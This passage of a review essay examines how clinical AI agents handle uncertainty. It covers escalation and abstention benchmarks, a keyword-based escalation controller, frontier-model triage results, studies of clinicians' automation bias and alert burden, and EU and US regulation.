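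It is harder to tell whether the filter alone could have done as well. According to an appendix caption, filtering is less effective than training with uncertainty, but all the results under it come from the trained agent. In the comparison of rewards, the figures for the adjusted reward were measured after filtering, and it is unclear whether the agent without the confidence reward had the filter too. If it did, built-in and added handling together beat added handling alone by 90% to 27% on the company database. Even then, the comparison would be with an agent that training had made worse, since more than twice as many of its claims were right before training.

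## Whether agents hand over the right cases

A planner normally gives a diagnosis once it has no useful questions left. In a clinic, the agent may have to stop earlier and hand the patient over. It can answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate, and it may do some of these well and others badly.

Suppose the agent becomes 95% sure that the man with chest pain has acute coronary syndrome. It doesn't need to ask anything else and has no reason to abstain, but it has to escalate because only clinicians can give the treatment he needs. If tests have instead ruled out a heart problem and the agent can't decide between reflux and gastritis, it is much less certain of the diagnosis but can safely keep the case. Whether to escalate depends on the chance that the patient needs a clinician. Whether to ask depends on whether the reply could change the decision, and whether to abstain depends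 on whether the evidence supports any answer. A confidence score usually estimates whether the agent's chosen answer or action is right, which is different from all three.

### One scenario, five versions

Zheng and colleagues tested all four actions on 400 synthetic episodes. They wrote 40 scenarios by hand, ten each for updating notes, looking up evidence, answering patients' messages and handling calls to a nurse line. Each scenario comes in two wordings and five variants:

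- Clean: the information is complete and consistent.
- Missing: a fact that the decision depends on is absent.
- Stale: an outdated automatic summary appears after the newer information.
- Conflicting: two sources disagree, or the patient plays down worrying findings.
- Late risk: a warning sign arrives after the request.

The right action can change from one variant to the next. An agent should answer a routine refill request, ask for the dose if it is missing, and escalate if the patient then reports symptoms of too much thyroid hormone.

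The researchers used 80 episodes for tuning and 320 for testing. The test episodes were based on 32 scenarios, and escalation was the reference action in 100 of the 320 episodes. They ran five open models with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters, each under two conditions, a neutral prompt and the uncertainty checklist. The table shows how often the models chose an acceptable action with the checklist.

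| Model | Clean | Missing | Stale | Conflicting | Late risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 9% | 91% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 44% | 61% | 41% | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 28% | 94% | 12% | 81% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 84% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 69% | 94% | 78% | 88% |

A model can do well on one variant just by defaulting to the same action. Qwen3-1.7B answered 91% of the requests it should have escalated, so its high scores on clean and stale episodes probably come from answering nearly everything. Gemma-3-4B tends to ask, which is usually right when a fact is missing but often wrong when nothing is missing. Only Qwen3.5-9B did reasonably well on all five variants, and it still missed 32% of the required escalations.

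### What the checklist changed

The checklist reduced missed escalations from 48% to 32% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 54% to 46% for Qwen3-4B. It made almost no difference to Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, which missed at least 90% of escalations with either prompt. Gemma-3-4B's missed escalations rose from 36% to 48% because the checklist led it to ask questions in cases it had previously escalated.

The models commonly asked for clarification when they should have escalated to a clinician. Llama-3.2-3B asked in 70% of the episodes that needed a clinician and escalated in 10%. The models often described the danger correctly, then chose too weak an action. In one episode, a clinician wanted to give a patient potassium because the morning result was low, but a newer result was dangerously high, with a note that the sample might be damaged. Gemma-3-4B explained the danger and then abstained, with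 a stated confidence of 0.95. Several models treated chest tightness on exertion in a 58-year-old smoker as a routine scheduling matter.

The stated confidence helped little in finding such errors. It averaged between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model, and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.54, and the AUROC for detecting wrong decisions ranged from 0.48 to 0.77. Zheng and colleagues tuned a rule that used only this confidence, and it left every model's actions unchanged.

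The scoring helps explain why. With 5 to 1 costs and 1 point for each correct choice, escalation pays above a probability of 0.25. More generally, if a miss loses *c* points, the threshold is

*p* = 2 / (3 + *c*)

This gives 0.5 for *c* = 1, 0.15 for *c* = 10 and 0.09 for *c* = 20. Suppose an agent is 85% confident that it should answer. Even if that figure is accurate and every error would be a missed escalation, the patient has only a 15% chance of needing a clinician, so at *c* = 5 the agent should keep the case.

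The confidence rule failed partly because of the cutoffs the researchers tried. Escalating all 320 episodes would have scored −0.375 points per episode, compared with −0.82 for Qwen3-1.7B and −0.69 for Llama-3.2-3B with the checklist. A cutoff strict enough to escalate everything would therefore have improved both models' scores, but the search probably didn't include one. That improvement wouldn't have come from the information in the confidence scores.

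### A controller that reads the case

Zheng and colleagues' controller combines the model's confidence with three signals from the text of the case:

R = w_u (1 − confidence) + w_c C + w_m M + w_h H

C is 1 if the text contains a listed phrase that suggests a conflict, and 0 otherwise. M and H are set the same way for missing information and high-risk symptoms. If R reaches the upper threshold, the controller escalates regardless of the model's choice. If R falls between the lower and upper thresholds and the model chose to answer, the controller makes the model ask for clarification instead. Otherwise the model's choice stands.

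For example, suppose the weights are 0.25 for doubt, 0.5 for conflicts, 0.25 for missing information and 1 for high-risk symptoms, with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. (These numbers are invented.) The agent is about to answer the man with chest pain with a confidence of 0.9. If the controller detects that his troponin is pending, R is 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.275, and the agent has to ask a question. If it also flags his aching jaw as a high-risk symptom, R rises to 1.275 and the case goes to a clinician. If the controller had detected neither, R would have stayed below 0.25 even at a confidence of 0.1, and the agent would have given its answer.

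The researchers tried 625 combinations of weights, along with different thresholds, on 80 tuning episodes from only eight scenarios. The test results were still much better than with either prompt.

| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Missed, checklist | Missed, controller | Unnecessary escalations, controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98% | 97% | 16% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90% | 90% | 16% | 15% |
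| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 46% | 16% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 48% | 12% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 32% | 24% | 7% |

The first two models behaved very differently without the controller but had identical results with it, so the word lists seem to have determined most of the escalation decisions. Removing the confidence term from the controller did not lower any model's score, and it raised Qwen3.5-9B's from 0.45 to 0.55 points per episode.

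The strongest model benefited least from the controller, and its share of acceptable actions fell from 85% to 82%. When Zheng and colleagues left out episodes with more than one acceptable action, its score was 0.693 with or without the controller. The result also depends on the penalty for a miss. If a miss loses 20 points and the controller's settings stay the same, Qwen3.5-9B with the controller scores −0.675, worse than escalating everyone.

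### When the wording changes

Each word list recognized all ten of its test phrases but none of ten paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath" or "unspecified" for "not stated". The researchers had chosen paraphrases that the lists did not contain, so the lists were certain to miss them. The lists could miss real messages too, since clinicians write "dyspnea" every day, but this test doesn't show how often that would happen.

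The lists also raised false alarms, flagging a rash with "no blisters" and past suicidal thoughts. One rule, which looked for "arm" followed by "numb", matched "pharmacy, lot number". When the researchers tuned the thresholds on three types of task and applied them to the fourth, the controller missed up to half of the required escalations.

A method that compares meanings instead of words recognized nine of the ten paraphrases for high-risk symptoms, six for conflicts and three for missing information. The method only had to choose among the three categories, so the test doesn't measure how often it would raise an alarm on a harmless message.

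One of the researchers wrote the reference actions, and no clinician reviewed them, so a "missed escalation" is a departure from that person's policy and may not have harmed a real patient. The researchers also knew the scenarios when they wrote the word lists, which probably made the controller look better than it would with messages from other sources. They did not test any frontier models.

### Offering an option to abstain

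Research on abstention has mostly used exam questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) presents MedAbstain, a benchmark built from 1,007 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a medical question bank. Each question has four versions: the original, one with "abstain" as an extra option, one without its most informative fact, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini chose and removed the fact.

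The table shows results for the licensing exam, without examples or instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, key fact removed | Correct, key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13% | 21% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 4% | 53% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 3% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 65% |

Qwen2.5-7B abstained often, but only 11 percentage points more often when the key fact was missing. GPT-4.1 was right most often and, according to the table, never abstained, even though 35% of its answers to the incomplete questions were wrong.

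The zero for GPT-4.1 needs checking because it may be a default value rather than a measurement. The published tables show exactly zero for all four GPT models in every setting, including those with no abstain option, where the entries for open models are blank. The prompt also discouraged abstention by stating that one option was correct and asking for the models' "best effort" to select it.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering the option increases uncertainty much more than removing information does. They measure uncertainty by the size of a conformal set of answers, but an extra option can enlarge that set even if the model understands nothing. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average set grew from 4.4 to 5.3 answers with the option and to 4.5 with the fact removed. For GPT-4.1, the better model, removing the fact had the larger effect, increasing the average from 1.9 to 2.7, while the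 option increased it only to 2.0.

Examples seemed to help some models. Given four worked examples per question, Qwen3-8B abstained on 6% of the complete questions and 29% of the incomplete ones, compared with 8% and 13% without examples. However, "abstain" was the right answer in about a quarter of the examples available for incomplete questions and in none of those for complete questions. The model may therefore have imitated the examples rather than detected that information was missing.

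In a small check of Qwen models' answers, human reviewers judged that an expert would abstain on 38 of 49 incomplete questions. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11. Machcha and colleagues report this as a precision of 71% and a recall of 13%, and say the models rarely abstained unnecessarily. But random abstention would have had a precision of about 78%, so these few cases provide no evidence that the models abstained on the right questions.

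### Looking for the missing evidence

*KnowGuard* has the agent search for what it still needs to know, rather than rate its own confidence. In this paper, abstaining means postponing the diagnosis and asking the patient another question. GPT-4 plays the doctor and starts with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A simulated patient reveals further facts when asked.

After each reply, the program searches a network of about 22,000 medical terms and more than 100,000 relations, drawn from over 300 World Health Organization guidelines. It ranks the results by similarity to the reply, by relevance as judged by a language model, and by how often the same terms have appeared before. Facts about the patient's population group, such as adolescents, rank slightly higher. GPT-4 then uses the top-ranked facts and the conversation to choose whether to ask a question or make a diagnosis. For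 a patient with abdominal pain, the search found a link between a class of HIV drugs and inflammation of the pancreas, which led to the right diagnosis.

The test used 3,061 cases from three collections. The table shows my averages across the three collections. Every method also used written reasoning and combined several answers.

| How GPT-4 decides whether to ask more | Accuracy | Turns per case |
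|---|---|---|
| Rates its confidence from 1 to 5 | 61% | 4.1 |
| Chooses from a scale with described levels of confidence | 64% | 5.7 |
| Decides yes or no | 69% | 13.0 |
| Reads the evidence from *KnowGuard* | 73% | 5.7 |

*KnowGuard* was about 9 percentage points more accurate than the described confidence scale with the same number of turns. This is good evidence that looking for relevant medical knowledge can guide questions better than self-rated confidence. It is harder to tell which part of the search matters. Without the ranking step and the preference for the patient's group, accuracy fell to about 69%, but the agent also asked questions for only about three turns, compared with nearly seven with the ranking step alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking more questions.

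The researchers report the weights that did best in nearly every comparison on these same cases. A small change to one weight lowered accuracy by almost 5 points on one collection. Another language model judged whether the diagnoses were right. Every case had an answer, so the results can't show whether the agent would have handed over a patient it could not diagnose.

### Frontier models

Nobody seems to have run Zheng and colleagues' episodes on frontier models, but three 2026 benchmarks test related decisions. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the same 1,200 simulated conversations. The agents could book appointments, request prescriptions, message a doctor and queue the patient for a video visit. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5, and an average of 3 counted as a pass.

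| Model | Completed the task | Clinical safety | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 98% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 91% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 94% | 36% |

The triage grade covers whether the agent asked enough questions, assessed the condition sensibly and recommended the right level of care. Agents often carried out an administrative request, such as booking an appointment, without checking whether the patient needed urgent help. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this too, even though it was the best diagnostician with cooperative patients in *MedDialBench*, where it also asked fewer questions than some other models. A model can evidently diagnose well when diagnosis is the task and still fail to screen a patient who asks only for an appointment.

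Clinicians checked the grading on 75 conversations. The two grading models came within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the category. That is a generous standard, because the frontier models' average triage grades were between 3.4 and 3.8 and a one-point difference could turn a pass into a failure. They also graded their own conversations, though they weren't told which model had produced them. The differences among the top four models are therefore less certain than the gap between them and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

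*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 2,005 decisions in cancer care. Some items required the model to stop and request a missing fact, such as a tumor's mutation status before choosing a drug. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other seven models, without scoring higher overall. In *PatientAgentBench*, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed the triage assessment less often than another model from its own company. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, two benchmarks with different tasks and grading methods suggest a similar weakness. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is weaker because its average triage grade was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's.

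All nine models failed the same 42% of the cancer items, but that figure probably overstates how often they were clinically wrong. A pipeline that relied partly on a language model wrote the guideline questions and answers, and the scoring program compared the wording of the models' answers with the reference answers, although two oncologists largely agreed with its grades on a sample of 225 items. For the 419 items from published case reports, the reference was the treatment the patient received. Such reports favor unusual cases, so a model could fail by recommending the standard treatment.

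*World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated record tasks when it should do nothing, passing 93.3% of those cases, than when it should act, passing 77.3%. This seems at first to contradict the earlier finding about GPT-5.5. A Gemini model showed a similar gap, passing 95.6% and 76.5%. The paper attributes the gap to better calibration for holding back, but an agent that never acted would pass every no-action case. Acting is also harder to get right, because the order needs the correct drug, dose and code. Differences between the tasks may explain why these results differ from the cancer results. It is probably easier to see from a normal potassium value that no replacement is needed than to notice that nobody has tested a tumor for a mutation.

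### Who recognizes the problem and who decides

These results count against the simplest way of adding uncertainty handling afterwards, which is to send cases to a clinician based on the agent's stated confidence. The confidence-only rule changed nothing, and the checklist helped two small models, harmed one and barely affected the others. A frontier model might follow the checklist better, but nobody has tested that on these episodes.

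The controller gives more support to handling uncertainty outside the language model. Developers can add it without retraining, and it acts before anyone carries out the model's decision. It can also force a question, though it can't choose which one. Its useful information came from what was missing, contradictory or dangerous in the case, rather than from the model's confidence. *KnowGuard* supports built-in handling for a similar reason. It supplies evidence that changes what the agent asks during the conversation, while the language model still makes the decision.

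Combining a language model with a fixed rule might work better than using either alone. Language models recognize "dyspnea" without a word list, and even the small ones often named the danger before choosing the wrong action. Developers could ask the model to list warning signs, conflicts and missing facts, then use a fixed rule based on stated penalties for wrong decisions to determine whether to escalate. In Zhan and colleagues' tests with faulty record systems, agents likewise improved more when given a finished decision than when given the evidence behind it.

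Frontier models would probably gain less from a better decision rule than small models would. In 3% to 9% of items in the cancer benchmark, frontier models reached the correct next step in their reasoning but didn't choose it. A better rule could correct those errors, but it couldn't help when the model had not recognized the problem.

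## Whether clinicians and patients benefit from expressed uncertainty

When an agent escalates a case or marks an answer as doubtful, the patient benefits only if someone then makes a better decision. If an agent flags 80% of its wrong answers and clinicians correct half of those, the flags prevent 40% of the errors. Flagging 90% of wrong answers would raise the share of errors prevented to 45%. Leaving the flagging rate at 80% but having clinicians correct 70% of the flagged errors would raise it to 56%. Improving how clinicians respond to flags may therefore matter more than improving the agent's uncertainty estimates. Experiments with clinicians give this idea some support, although few of them changed only the uncertainty that clinicians saw.

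### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A nurse makes an error of commission by reading "probably reflux" in the agent's note and sending the man with chest pain home despite his aching jaw. A nurse makes an error of omission by never looking into his symptoms because the agent raised no alarm.

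*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammogram experiment that shows how large the effect can be. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
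| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience also mattered in a newer simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which showed 20 residents breast cancer risk estimates from a language model. Advanced residents' odds of accepting a wrong estimate were about a tenth of early-stage residents' odds. An agent that escalates to the least experienced person on duty may therefore get a much weaker check than its developers expect.

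### When the evidence looks convincing

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an agent that ran on the open model Llama-4 Scout. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and searches again if it judges the evidence insufficient. 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

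Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their behavior depended strongly on whether they thought at least one source supported CORA.

| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician wrong: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong and the physician right: physician held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

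Chanda and colleagues emphasize the 15 cases in which physicians gave up a right answer because a wrong one seemed well supported. But the same table shows that physicians rejected correct advice 61 times when their own answer was wrong, and followed wrong advice only 17 times when their own answer had been right. The published counts imply that CORA by itself was right in 87.5% of these decisions, more often than the physicians who used it. Even when no source seemed to support CORA and only one of CORA and the physician was right, CORA was right in 50 of 75 cases.

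This count treats all errors as equally harmful, and exam questions can't test whether they are. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources. Physicians who already found an answer plausible may have been more likely to rate its sources as supportive, so the table does not show that the sources caused the changes.

An uncertainty estimate may also fail to flag a wrong answer that has convincing sources. Decision2Care's confidence score, for instance, would have reassured clinicians about the four wrong diagnoses that followed convincing imaging reports.

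### Showing the uncertainty itself

The closest experiment on displays of an LLM's uncertainty tested lay people instead of clinicians. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 US adults with a degree and no medical job each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the model's answers were wrong. All participants saw the same answers. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty, and the others each saw one of three uncertainty displays.

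| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step of the argument | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Color on each uncertain word | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays clearly changed accuracy or the time people took. Coloring uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. Showing a score for each step made them check less, and they searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants felt able to judge the answer from the display alone. A detailed display can therefore replace checking even when it is meant to encourage it.

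The researchers did not select for answers with accurate uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reflect current practice, in which models often remain confident when wrong. The results are therefore little guide to how people would respond to accurate scores. The participants were also answering set questions, and a patient worried about his own chest pain may read a warning differently.

Comparable experiments with clinicians mostly used image classifiers, and their results conflict. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) showed 28 US clinicians suggestions for breast ultrasounds from a classifier that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores increased trust but also led to overreliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. With low scores, clinicians agreed with the classifier less and took longer. Everyone saw the displays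 in the same order, so practice and fatigue may have affected comparisons between displays.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' average trust was 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones, so they apparently paid little attention to the difference. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that software had drawn on spinal scans. When the software showed its uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. That saves time if the outlines are right, but the reported measures don't show whether physicians caught more of the wrong ones.

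A model can also express doubt by listing several diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received such a list for radiology cases were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without advice (95% interval −4 to 9). Those who received standard answers were 5 points more accurate, but neither difference was statistically clear. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), there is no single best way for a person to use a conformal set. A nurse who receives the set "reflux, acute coronary syndrome" knows that both are possible, but not which is more likely or by how much.

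Software can also withhold doubtful advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomized 259 clinicians to work without AI, with all of an AI model's predictions, or with potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives, possibly because clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers chose what to withhold using the known diagnoses, plus some deliberate errors, but a system in clinical use wouldn't have those diagnoses.

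This result matters for any agent that abstains, because clinicians may handle a case differently after the agent hands it back than they would have without AI. A message such as "no assessment, because the troponin result is pending" might prevent the misunderstanding, but the study did not test such a message.

### The cost of too many warnings

Clinicians can also ignore good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists adopted correct advice in only 10% of the cases where their first answer was wrong. They kept their own correct answer in 86% of the cases where the advice was wrong. For CORA, the figures were 64% and 65%. The tasks and tools differed, but the contrast suggests a warning to be skeptical could help one group of users and harm another.

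The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found overreliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies. Other studies reported that clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost trust after seeing a few errors even when the tool performed as well as expected. Expressed uncertainty can also create work, and general practice trainees in Germany interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* worried that language models would suggest so many possible diagnoses that doctors would order excessive tests.

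Warnings can accumulate quickly. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases, of which 50 need a clinician. It escalates 80% of those (80% sensitivity) and 10% of the others (90% specificity). Clinicians then receive 135 cases, of which only 40 (30%) needed escalation. The share would be much higher in Zheng and colleagues' test episodes, where far more cases required escalation. A more cautious threshold might produce the results in the table's second row.

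| Sensitivity and specificity | Caught | Missed | Unnecessary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.90 | 40 | 10 | 95 |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 45 | 5 | 190 |

The cautious setting catches five more patients but adds 95 unnecessary reviews, so it is worthwhile only if a missed escalation is at least 19 times as bad as an unnecessary one. This calculation also assumes that clinicians review a longer queue as carefully as a shorter one. If they overlook 5% of the genuine cases in the shorter queue and 15% in the longer one, both settings lead to the right action for about 38 patients, so the additional reviews provide no benefit.

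Reviewing AI output also takes time. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which 92 physicians worked through written treatment cases. GPT-4 improved their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. If each escalated case took two extra minutes, the first setting would add four and a half hours of work and the second nearly eight.

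### More caution without better discrimination

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, September 2026) shows the same tradeoff in real patients' records. Delayed cerebral ischemia is a shortage of blood flow to the brain that can develop in the days after an aneurysm bursts. GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists used the records of 216 patients at a Turkish hospital to predict each patient's risk, first from data for day 1, then with data for day 3 added, and then with day 5. A separate panel of three physicians determined who had developed the condition. The main analysis covered 201 patients, 60 of whom had developed it.

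| Measure across the three predictions | GPT-5.5 | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for predicting ischemia | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Patients with ischemia rated "low risk" | 3% to 12% | 12% to 23% |
| Patients without ischemia rated "low risk" | 31% | about 53% |

The model falsely reassured fewer patients because it rated fewer patients as low risk. It was no better than the specialists at telling patients with ischemia from those without. On average, it falsely reassured about 4 of the 60 patients with ischemia, compared with about 10 for a specialist. It also withheld a low-risk rating from about 98 of the 141 patients without ischemia, compared with about 66 for a specialist. With the earlier penalties of 5 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, avoiding six misses removes 30 points and raising 32 extra false alarms adds 32, so the total penalties are about equal. The specialists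 could probably have matched the model by lowering their threshold.

The model's stated confidence was of little use for telling correct predictions from wrong ones. It averaged about 74 out of 100 for correct predictions and 73 for wrong ones, and about a quarter of the predictions rated at least 75 were wrong. Ay and colleagues warn that showing such scores to clinicians could encourage unwarranted trust.

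The study has other limits. It left out patients who died or were transferred before day 5, and those patients were more severely ill. In 16 of the 60 patients, the ischemia was already documented by day 5, so the later records may have reflected it. Without those 16 patients, the model's predictions hardly improved as more data came in. An existing score for brain swelling on the first scan also reached an AUROC of 0.72. Nobody used the model's predictions to treat patients, so the study can't show whether its caution would have prevented any harm.

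### Evidence from routine care

Most research on clinical agents goes no further than this. Most of the 557 studies that Fan and colleagues reviewed relied on public benchmarks, simulations, past records or small expert assessments. Ardic likewise finds relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice. One of the developers of BODHI, the framework that makes models ask more questions, told Managed Healthcare Executive that it has so far been tried only on written cases (*Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, 2026).

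At least one randomized trial has been run in real care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes for patients who had used a chatbot called PreA with notes for patients who had not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in recorded diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. They take this as evidence that physicians did not simply copy the chatbot's conclusions, but one would expect the same result if physicians largely ignored them. The trial can't show what expressing uncertainty adds, because the groups differed in whether patients used the chatbot.

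Evidence on remote consultations is no stronger. The systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* rates the certainty that AI improves diagnosis as low. It rates both real-world groups it examined as at high risk of bias, partly because of commercial involvement.

A hospital that introduces an agent could collect some of the missing evidence itself. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic) recommends monitoring how many alerts an agent sends and how often clinicians override it. Clinicians' acceptance doesn't prove that a decision was right, which is also a problem for HetMedAgent's moving threshold. The hospital would therefore also have to check a sample of accepted and overridden decisions against what happened to the patients.

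### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be appropriately accurate, to come with instructions that state their accuracy and known limitations, and to let people oversee and override them. Article 14 names automation bias and requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

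A US law in force since 2016 exempts some decision support software from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images or advises patients directly. For AI that counts as a device, the FDA's nonbinding draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe its performance and limitations to users.

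Neither the EU's requirements nor the US exemption specifies where a system computes its uncertainty, so developers could follow any of the three positions. The US condition does affect what clinicians should see, because they can review a note that the troponin result is pending, but not a confidence score of 0.85 with no explanation.
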